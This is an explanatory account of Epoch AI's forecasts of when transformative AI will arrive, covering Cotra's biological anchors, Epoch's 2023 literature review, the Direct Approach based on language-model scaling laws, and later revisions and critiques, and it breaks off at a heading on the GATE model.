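# When transformative AI will arrive: Epoch's timeline models and its researchers' forecasts, 2022 to 2026

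## 2022 to January 2023: the founding question, biological anchors and Epoch's review of forecasts

Epoch AI is a research organisation that measures trends in machine learning and uses them to forecast advanced artificial intelligence. It announced itself on 23 June 2022, under the name Epoch, with the mission of clarifying when and how transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. TAI means AI whose effect on society would be as large as that of the industrial revolution. Forecasters usually express their views on when AI will arrive as a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a given milestone. They often summarise a timeline by its median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached the milestone.

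Epoch AI's seven founders were Jaime Sevilla (director), Tamay Besiroglu (associate director), Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. They started work in April. By the time of its *2022 impact report*, the group had 13 staff and a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which also employed several people who wrote about AI timelines.

The founders planned to collect data on two decades of machine learning, extrapolate the trends, and build quantitative models of when advanced AI would appear. The trends would supply numbers for the models, and building the models would show which trends most needed measuring. The founders had already published a dataset on the training compute of more than 100 AI systems. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. They based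 their modelling at first on other people's work, above all a long draft report that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had released in 2020.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's draft runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices, and Ho suspected few people had read it all. In May 2022 he wrote a visual explanation for Epoch AI, *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"*. Cotra's model replaces the question of when TAI will arrive with the more tractable question of when some project could afford enough compute to train a single transformative system.

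The substitution assumes that compute is the main bottleneck, and Ho gives several reasons for thinking so. Many of the algorithms that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute to run them on. The compute used in training had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a system's performance to its size and training data, also suggested regular returns to larger training runs. Training one giant network is a brute-force route to TAI, and a cleverer route could get there sooner, so the year in which such training becomes affordable might serve as a soft upper bound on the arrival date.

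Cotra first estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 algorithms, then estimates when a project could pay for that much.

She bases the compute requirement on the human brain, the one existing proof that general intelligence is possible. Because "the compute that trained the brain" can be defined in several ways, she uses six hypotheses, called the biological anchors.

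The lifetime anchor counts the operations a brain performs while a child grows into an adult of 32. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) multiplies about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by about 10⁹ seconds to get 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raises this estimate by a factor of 1,000, partly because existing systems need far more data than a person does. The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumes an average population of 10²¹ ancestors, each performing about as much computation as a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), over 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. For comparison, training Google's language model PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

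The other four anchors take the brain's processing speed as their starting point and ask how much training a network of that speed would need. Cotra computes this as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the number of operations the system performs per subjective second (the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second), P is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network, and K and α are constants from a scaling law. The term K × P^α gives the number of data points that training requires. H is the effective horizon length: roughly, how much experience the system needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For a network that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, H might be the length of the sentence. For one that has to learn how to pick up a new profession, it might be months or years.

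The formula gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP with Cotra's central values for a short-horizon system (F of 10¹⁶, P of 3 × 10¹⁴, H of 32 subjective seconds, K of 1,700 and α of 0.8). Her median for this case is lower, around 10³¹ FLOP. She multiplied probability distributions and then adjusted them, so her median need not equal the product of the central values.

The three neural network anchors differ only in H. The short one ranges from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, the medium one up to a million (about a week and a half) and the long one up to a billion (about 32 years). Under the genome anchor, the horizon is also long, but the network needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

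Ho and Cotra give slightly different figures for some of these:

| Anchor | Weight (Ho) | Weight (Cotra) | Median FLOP (Ho) | Median FLOP (Cotra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 20% | 10³² | 10³¹ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 15% | 10³⁷ | 10³⁸ |
| Genome | 10% | 10% | 10³³ | 3 × 10³³ |
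| Evolution | 10% | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ |
| None of these (more compute needed) | 10% | 10% | – | – |

Cotra adds the weights of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors to get 35%, so the short-horizon anchor must have a weight of 20%. The three neural network anchors together have 65% of the weight, so most of the forecast depends on them, and they span about six orders of magnitude.

Horizon length is therefore the crux, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her case for long horizons starts with how slowly networks learn. By 2020, the language model GPT-3 had been trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading, yet it was still much less useful than a person in virtually any language-based job. A transformative system would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution gave people that ability by selecting over generations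 that lasted months or years, so training might need feedback over similar spans. Shorter horizons might be enough because human raters can reward a good move at once instead of waiting for its distant result, long chains of reasoning break down into short steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. Cotra concluded that the medium range was most likely.

She also adjusted for the fact that no one had yet built TAI. If 10²³ FLOP, about what DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar used, were enough, some company would presumably have built it already. She therefore ruled out everything below that level and lowered the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and barely changed the longer-horizon anchors.

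### From compute to dates

Three trends determine when a project can afford the required compute. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for a given result roughly every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it approached a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

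Until a ceiling is reached, these rates compound to growth of about 2.4-fold a year in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. This assumes that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result every three years. Effective compute then grows by an order of magnitude in a little under three years, and by the six orders of magnitude between a short and a long horizon in about 16 years.

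The model's probability of TAI by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the compute a project could afford by then. If none of the anchors suffices, Cotra assumes that TAI will not arrive this century. Ho reports the resulting probabilities as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

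Cotra thought the curve was too high for the early years, since unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and too low for the late ones, by which time researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up 2020 algorithms. When she released the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had put her effort into the structure and that the particular numbers were "very much in flux". This was most true of the second half, where she had spent relatively little time on the three affordability trends, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Later data showed that she had set the growth of effective compute too low, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts.

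The dates change a lot when those inputs change. Cotra's conservative settings put the median at 2090 and her aggressive settings put it at 2040, as *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, kept Cotra's compute requirement but replaced her trends with median forecasts from superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting events, in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. They expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years and compute prices to halve every 4.1 years. These forecasts moved the model's median to about 2090, and the spending forecast made the biggest difference.

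The same exercise shows that a model's output can differ greatly from what the people who supplied its inputs believe. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, defining TAI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, the median answer was 3.75%. Many of them would presumably have rejected the model's anchors.

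Cotra's forecast moved in the opposite direction in August 2022, when she published a personal update that changed her median from 2050 to 2040. She had lowered the level of AI capability she counted as transformative, and she thought it more likely that scaling up deep learning would be enough to reach it.

### The review of January 2023

By then there were several other forecasts, and they disagreed by decades or centuries. In January 2023 Epoch AI published a *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* by Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Jaime Sevilla, which put ten of them on a common scale. Five came from explicit models. The other five were judgements that a person or group had reached after weighing the models and evidence they found relevant.

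Biological anchors uses what forecasters call the inside view, reasoning from the detailed causes of progress, while Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors uses the outside view, which relies on base rates and history. Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far, and asks how likely the next one is to succeed. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the classical tool for this problem, the chance of success after n straight failures is 1/(n + 2). If each year from 1956, when the field is usually said to have begun, counts as one trial, the chance of success in the year after 64 failures is 1 in 66. The rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for AI, so Davidson generalises it to allow lower starting values. He also varies the start date and tries other definitions of a trial, such as a year of one researcher's work. The resulting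 median date is after 2100.

The insight-based model, another outside view, starts from a guess at the fraction of necessary discoveries already made and assumes that the rest will come at the steady pace seen since 1945. The phase-transition model builds on Robin Hanson's work on economic history. It estimates when the next shift to a much more productive mode of growth is due, based on how many times the world economy doubled between past shifts. Linking that shift to AI requires a further assumption. The remaining model concerns whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. It estimates separately when hardware, funding, scanning and neuroscience will be good enough, and takes the latest of the four dates.

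The judgements came from five sources. AI Impacts, a research group, sent a survey to 4,271 machine-learning researchers in 2022 and received 738 replies. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, supplied the combined prediction of 314 users as of October 2022. Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, contributed the views of eight members, which the authors updated after the team shortened its timelines in January 2023. The last two were Cotra's personal update and the view of the writer Holden Karnofsky, who gave TAI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

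Eight Epoch staff members then weighted each forecast by how trustworthy they thought it was. For forecasts based on models, they judged how likely the model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right. For forecasts based on judgement, they assessed how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated, meaning that events the forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median | Average weight |
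|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insight-based model | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Models combined | 27% | 2089 | |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal view | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
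| Karnofsky | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Judgements combined | 57% | 2045 | |

The two favourite models were by Cotra and Davidson, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, Epoch's funder. Davidson was also an adviser to Epoch. Individual staff members' weights differed widely from the averages, ranging from 0.14 to 0.83 for biological anchors.

Wynroe and colleagues combined the two groups by different rules. For models they took a weighted linear average of the probabilities. Their reasoning was that each model starts from its own assumptions, so the overall chance of TAI by some year is the chance that the first model's assumptions hold times what that model predicts, plus the same product for the second, and so on. The staff weights stand in for the chance that each set of assumptions is right. By 2050 this gives

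0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.16 × 8% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% ≈ 29%

The published figure is 27%. Rounding in the weights does not seem to explain the gap, because the eight individual responses average 0.52 for biological anchors and 0.14 for phase transitions, which raises the sum to about 30%. The gap probably comes from the smooth curves (gamma distributions) that the authors fitted to each forecast before averaging. The same hand calculation is off by similar amounts for 2030 (6% against a published 8%) and 2100 (51% against 54%).

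Judgements called for another rule, since each forecaster has already weighed up the competing assumptions and the task is to pool their information. Here the authors used the geometric mean of odds, which they regarded as good forecasting practice. A probability p becomes odds of p/(1 − p), so 60% becomes 1.5. Each forecaster's odds are raised to the power of that forecaster's weight, and the results multiplied together:

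1.50^0.40 × 1.70^0.23 × 1.50^0.17 × 0.79^0.12 × 0.67^0.08 ≈ 1.34

Odds of 1.34 correspond to a probability of 1.34/2.34, or 57%, which matches the published figure.

Daniel Eth objected to the linear rule for models in the comments on the forum copy of *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, 2023). He pointed out that brain emulation is a separate route to TAI, and that only one route needs to succeed. If emulation had a 25% chance by 2050 and machine learning an independent 47%, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 60%, whereas any average of the two would be below 47%. Sevilla answered that many of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, already allow for emulation implicitly. That is fair for Davidson's trials, which do not depend on how AI gets built, but not for biological anchors, which has half the weight and considers only the training of a large network.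 In practice, the objection made little difference because emulation had a weight of 0.03.

The authors warned that the combined model figure was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the aggregation method, but at least for the 2050 figure, the weights matter more. Applying the geometric mean of odds to the models lowers the hand-calculated 29% to 24%. Keeping the linear average and using one staff member's weights at a time gives figures between 16% and 41%.

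The inputs also had problems. The ten forecasts do not describe the same event. Samotsvety's members were predicting a system that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, while the emulation model dates the simulation of a brain. Some of the curves were also fitted to very few points. Karnofsky had given "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, but the authors fitted his curve only to his figures for 2060 and 2100, and it gave 24% by 2030. They cautioned that such a fit would miss important parts of what he believed. They also said that the weights expressed the relative trustworthiness of the forecasts and did not necessarily reflect the staff's all-things-considered views, so neither 2089 nor 2045 was Epoch's own prediction.

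Another reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much weight to give each of these two medians, which are 44 years apart. The review does not combine them into a single figure. According to the review, most of the judges were probably taking an inside view, based on recent progress in machine learning, which would explain much of the gap. The judgements also depended partly on the models. Cotra's personal timeline came from her own model with revised inputs, and staff who trusted the model tended to trust her.

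Biological anchors therefore had a large weight on both sides of the review, and the model's compute requirement still depended on an analogy with the brain. Epoch's alternative, the Direct Approach of 2023, kept the same general form but derived the requirement from language model scaling laws, as Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* describes.

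## 2023: the Direct Approach, a forecast from language-model scaling laws

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch thought that biological anchors had too many free parameters and gave too vague an answer. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), they objected that Cotra's anchors together gave compute requirements spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. Her model also dated only the arrival of TAI and made no predictions about weaker systems, so nobody could test it before TAI arrived.

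Their alternative starts from how language models learn, which is by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts, and scaling laws forecast how the loss falls as developers add compute. But forecasters could not tell how low the loss would have to be before a model could replace a scientist. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed converting the loss into the length of text a model could write before an expert noticed that no human had written it.

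### Why imitation gives an upper bound

The Direct Approach assumes that a model is as competent as a human expert if a judge cannot tell their work apart, because any defect that mattered would let the judge do so. Alan Turing's imitation game relies on the same intuition. However, a system can be competent without imitating humans, as a very strong Go program can play unlike any human. The compute needed to imitate an expert is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed to match one, since developers may find a system that does the same work with less compute but would not pass for human.

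Under the scaling law, perfect imitation would take infinite compute, so the model only has to sustain the imitation for long enough. Its k-performance is the average number of samples, such as tokens or chess moves, that a judge needs to reliably distinguish its output from a human expert's. A chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves against a grandmaster judge would pass for a grandmaster in almost any single game, because most games end sooner.

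For TAI, the task is writing scientific papers, since cheap automated science would probably transform the economy. Barnett assumed that a model could reliably write good papers only if it could also do the work behind them, such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments.

### From loss to tokens to compute

The scaling law came from DeepMind. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

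L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. In theory it equals the entropy of natural text, meaning its inherent unpredictability. The other two terms are the penalties for too few parameters and too little data. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and researchers usually call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law.

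Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so developers can spend a fixed budget on more parameters (N) or more data (D). With the best split, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^−0.154, where C is training compute and 0.154 is αβ/(α + β).

A model's cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of human text plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the real distribution of text. If E is the entropy, the loss above E is the divergence, written Δ and measured in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms.

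Δ is also the average evidence per token available to an ideal judge, who knows both distributions exactly. Suppose this judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. The judge then stops when the logarithm of the odds reaches ln 9, or about 2.20, in either direction. The judge is right nine times out of ten, so the average net evidence is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 ≈ 1.76 nats, which takes about 1.76/Δ tokens to collect.

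The derivation makes two simplifications. First, Barnett and Besiroglu model language as a stationary ergodic process, roughly one whose statistics stay the same over time and show up fully in a long enough sample. They do this because the basic test assumes independent samples, whereas each word in a text depends on the words before it, but they acknowledge that real language doesn't fit the model. Second, the scaling law gives only the divergence that applies when the judge reads human text. When the judge reads the model's text, the reverse divergence applies, and it can be larger or smaller.

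People are slower judges than the ideal one, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence from each token by a constant, the slowdown factor S. If a token is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, the ideal judge's log odds move by 0.69, and those of a person with a slowdown factor of 53 move by 0.013. A judge who noticed only one token in 53 would do equally badly on average. The result is

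k = S × 1.76/Δ

For Chinchilla, the two penalty terms are 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083 and 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163, so Δ is about 0.247. An ideal judge would need about 7 tokens to recognise its text as machine-written, and a person with a slowdown factor of 53 would need about 380. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, 15 times as many, so Δ has to fall 15-fold, to about 0.017, before that person would need a whole paper. Δ shrinks slowly with compute, so this takes about 40 million times Chinchilla's training compute, or roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

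In the Direct Approach, requiring a text ten times as long multiplies the compute needed by about three million, as does making the slowdown factor ten times smaller. In Cotra's formula, a horizon ten times as long multiplies the compute needed by only ten.

In his accompanying post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett suggested choosing a slowdown factor by asking how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently. Someone who thought Chinchilla could write a coherent tweet but not a short blog post would pick a factor of at least 10 but below 50. He used this kind of reasoning to reach a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a hard upper bound of about 10⁴⁰.

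### The interactive model

In May 2023 Epoch released an interactive model that converted the compute requirement into dates. Epoch polled its staff for the two most uncertain inputs, the length of text required and the slowdown factor. The poll gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the length, which implies a median of about 21,000, or almost four average papers. The slowdown factor had a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290.

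If these two inputs are independent, they alone give the compute requirement an 80% interval of about 18 orders of magnitude. The Direct Approach was therefore hardly more precise than biological anchors, but it had the advantage that experiments could reduce the uncertainty in its inputs.

Uncertainty about the scaling law widens the range further. The model gives α and β separate normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Lowering both by one standard deviation raises the requirement in the worked example to about 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP. With those lower values, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 0.95 nats above E instead of 0.25, so part of the spread comes from combinations of α and β that are inconsistent with the original training runs.

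Part of the resulting distribution lay below the amount of compute that developers had already used. An early version of Barnett's notebook gave about a 12% chance that TAI already existed, and a reader pointed out that this was higher than its chance of TAI arriving between then and 2027. Barnett replied that 12% was not that bad for a model built without using the fact that TAI did not yet exist, and that he did not yet know how best to correct for this.

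Epoch modelled the arrival of TAI as a random process whose yearly rate rises with the size of the largest training run. It then updated the rate on eight years in which the largest run was about 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵, all without TAI. This lowered the probability that TAI requires less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest run at the time, or only a little more. Simply deleting everything below 10²⁵ would have left an implausible jump in the distribution at that point.

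Epoch added a second adjustment in July 2023 because the method gives an upper bound. The adjustment multiplies each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰.

Three further components determine when a project can meet the requirement:

- **Algorithms.** Efficiency improves by 0.24 to 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, a rate that Epoch researchers measured in computer vision. The model multiplies this by a polled factor for how well the rate carries over to potentially transformative systems, and progress slows as it approaches a limit.
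- **Spending.** The largest run costs $61 million in 2023. Spending then grows by 146% to 246% a year until it approaches a ceiling of between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product.
- **Hardware.** A dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2023, and more as chips become faster and more specialised. Specialisation can add at most a 250-fold gain.

At these rates, $61 million buys about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. Each simulation draws a value for every uncertain input, then multiplies spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic gains for each year. TAI arrives in the first year when the product exceeds the requirement.

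### How the dates moved

The current version gives a 57% chance of TAI by 2030, with a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Earlier versions gave later medians. Hadshar recorded the default output in 2023, and Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* recorded it again in May 2024.

| Version | Median | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
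| First notebook, early 2023 | about 2041 | – | – | *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* |
| Interactive model, 2023 | 2036 | 70% | 80% | Hadshar |
| Interactive model, May 2024 | 2033 | – | 79% | Convergence Analysis |
| Current version | 2029 | 85% | 91% | Epoch AI |

The revision log explains some of the changes. In July 2023 Epoch replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the computer-vision measurement, and in August it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations. In October it raised spending growth from 34–91% a year to the present range, because it had decided to follow the trend for all significant systems in its dataset rather than only the largest.

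The October revision greatly shortens the time spending takes to reach its ceiling. The midpoint of that ceiling is about $165 billion at 2023 levels of gross world product. Starting from $61 million, spending reaches that midpoint in about 16 years at the old growth rate and about 7 years at the new one.

The log ends in March 2024, when Epoch disabled the interactive controls, so it contains no explanation of the later change from 2033 to 2029. The technical appendix still lists the older inputs for spending and algorithms.

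Epoch did not present any of these dates as its authors' all-things-considered views. Barnett wrote that the framework "might end up being useless for forecasting TAI", and that he considered this the most likely outcome. He published it because he thought existing models were probably even worse.

### Is the scaling law good enough?

Barnett had warned against trusting the Chinchilla formula too much, and Epoch later found errors in it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data on 240 training runs from a published scatter plot, reading each run's size and compute from its position and its loss from its colour. The published formula fitted these points badly, mostly because DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their optimisation software had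 also stopped before finding the best fit. Their confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. In the worked example, they lower Chinchilla's excess loss to 0.157 and the compute requirement to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a hundredth of the earlier figure. Convergence Analysis found a similar shift in Epoch's notebook, where the median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The notebook uses somewhat different assumptions from the interactive model.

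Epoch AI still lists the old fit for the interactive model, with A given as 306, probably a misprint for 406. If the code also used 306, the requirement in the example would fall by about half, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Even a well-fitted formula may fail far outside the range of its data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the loss of runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions got worse as the gap widened, and the worked example extrapolates by a factor of 40 million. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the formula's guidance on dividing compute between parameters and data is robust, but the Direct Approach needs the loss itself. The Direct Approach also assumes that developers follow this guidance.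 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they often train small models on far more data than is optimal, because small models are cheap to run.

Readers of Barnett's post questioned what E means. One argued that it is only the loss a particular architecture would approach on a particular dataset. The same reader added that people predict tokens worse than language models do, so a low loss cannot indicate human-level reasoning. Barnett agreed that E equals the entropy of text only for a sufficiently flexible model, and that real models would probably fall short because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. He rejected the comparison with human prediction because his method depends on how well people can detect a model's writing, which is a different skill from predicting tokens.

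Later fits support the point about datasets. The coefficients in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) imply an E of about 1.87 for C4, a collection of web text, compared with the corrected 1.82 for DeepMind's data. A model must get within 0.017 nats of E to pass for human over a whole paper. Both the difference of about 0.05 between these estimates and the standard error of the corrected E, 0.03, are larger than that margin.

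### Does imitation measure scientific ability?

A model with low loss on web text may still lack scientific skill. One reader noted that the scaling law has no term for data quality. Developers who had used up the available scientific papers could keep lowering the average loss by adding unrelated text, without improving the model's scientific ability. Another reader pointed out that most science requires observing the world, and that training a model to do this might follow a different scaling law. A third doubted that the length of a paper was the right horizon, since even a short equation can take a long chain of reasoning to find.

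Barnett accepted much of this. He had no scaling data for scientific work, and he called the assumption that TAI would follow from AI that reasons well "questionable". He wanted to estimate how hard it is to train a model that thinks reliably over long sequences. He thought such models could go beyond their training data, and gave GPT-3.5's poetry as an example.

The objections still weaken the claim that the calculated compute requirement is an upper bound. If imitating a scientist for 5,600 tokens takes more compute than imitating ordinary web text of the same length, the calculated requirement is too low.

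Reinforcement learning creates the opposite problem, because it rewards a model for results, such as a correct proof or a working program, rather than for matching human text. A model trained this way could become a better scientist with no improvement in its pretraining loss, even as its writing became easier to tell from a person's. The upper bound could still hold but be a poor guide to the actual date.

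The forecaster Nuño Sempere criticized the slowdown factor in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), though he called the approach elegant and recommended publication. He pointed out that judges who knew they were slow could correct for it by updating faster, and thought it more likely that people misread some of the evidence and update in the wrong direction. He also questioned the derivation's assumption that judges stop close to their confidence threshold. If a model writes almost perfectly but occasionally makes an obvious slip, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures, one slip could take a judge from doubt to near-certainty.

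Barnett and Besiroglu had designed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and good calibration. Comparing how much they read with how much an ideal judge would need to read would give the factor, and repeating the test with other models would show whether it is constant. Barnett and Besiroglu also proposed calculating the compute needed for human-level noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing it with what developers had used. Epoch AI still describes the slowdown factor as perhaps the most subjective input to the Direct Approach, because there is no reliable data on trained judges.

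Measurements could move the forecast by decades. When Convergence Analysis narrowed the slowdown factor's 80% interval from 7–433 to 5–100, the median date moved from 2033 to 2039. An interval of 2–5, which describes judges who are almost ideal and therefore hard to fool, gave a median of 2076. Requiring texts ten times as long gave a median of 2057.

### Other forecasters' inputs

The forecast also depends on inputs that look less uncertain. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar replaced Epoch's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from the 2022 tournament she had used to test biological anchors. The superforecasters' inputs, which included spending growth of only 6% to 11% a year, moved the median from 2036 to 2065. Inputs from the tournament's experts, who specialized in AI, existential risk and other fields, moved it to 2052. Spending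 growth again made the biggest difference. Some of the research behind Epoch's inputs came out only after the tournament had closed.

The model gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts' inputs. As with biological anchors, these outputs were far higher than the forecasters' direct answers, which were only 16% even for the experts.

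## 2022 to 2026: correcting the compute models with measured trends

Epoch was collecting the data researchers needed to measure how fast effective compute was growing towards the requirements in biological anchors and the Direct Approach, though nobody could check the requirements themselves in advance.

Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch's founders, re-ran Cotra's model in late 2022 with inputs he found more plausible. He described the result in a personal post, *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022).

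| Input or result | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Speed of a transformative system, relative to the brain | 10 times | about a third |
| Weight of the lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% |
| Weight of the short, medium and long horizons | 20%, 30%, 15% | 24%, 35%, 17% |
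| Weight of the genome and evolution anchors | 10% each | 1% and 3% |
| Median date | about 2052 | about 2036 |

Hobbhahn thought a network might need fewer operations than a brain because it can learn from more data. He shortened the algorithmic halving time because language models seemed to be improving faster than the image classifiers on which Cotra based her figure. Her estimate also left out compilers, programming libraries and other software that gets more work out of each chip, as well as any help AI gives AI researchers.

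His expectation of slower hardware progress was the only disagreement that pushed his date back, and he later withdrew it. He had relied on chip speeds for 32-bit arithmetic, but AI developers use less precise formats and specialised circuits, which have improved faster.

Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident, because it treats the halving times for algorithms and compute prices as single fixed values. Over 15 years, a halving time of three years cuts the compute needed 32-fold, and one of 18 months cuts it about 1,000-fold. Cotra's wide distribution for the compute requirement does not include this uncertainty. To allow for it, and for disruptions such as wars, Hobbhahn gave his personal forecast a wider spread and a median of 2041. He later moved the median to 2030 or earlier.

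### AI that speeds up AI research

Tom Davidson created a new model that included the missing help from AI. He presented it in January 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023). Epoch wrote the code, ran the simulations and built a website where readers can change the inputs (Epoch AI, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*).

Davidson kept a compute requirement in the style of biological anchors. His central value for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive tasks people do, was 10³⁶ FLOP using 2022 algorithms. He then divided software and hardware research into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of these tasks, adding to the total research effort. The extra research improves algorithms and chips, which raises effective compute further.

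The strength of this loop depends partly on how much research each improvement takes. Davidson's model assumes that doubling the research input to software yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, or about a 2.4-fold gain. The loop's strength also depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them, which Davidson put at about four orders of magnitude. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) reports that he expected AI to take about three years to go from doing 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing 100%.

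According to Astral Codex Ten, the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives 2040 for the same model with Davidson's chosen settings. The dates may differ because 2043 is the median of many simulations, while 2040 comes from a single run.

Later work at Epoch questioned how strong the feedback would be. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of automated researchers might progress slowly if they could not easily divide their work and recombine the results.

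### GATE

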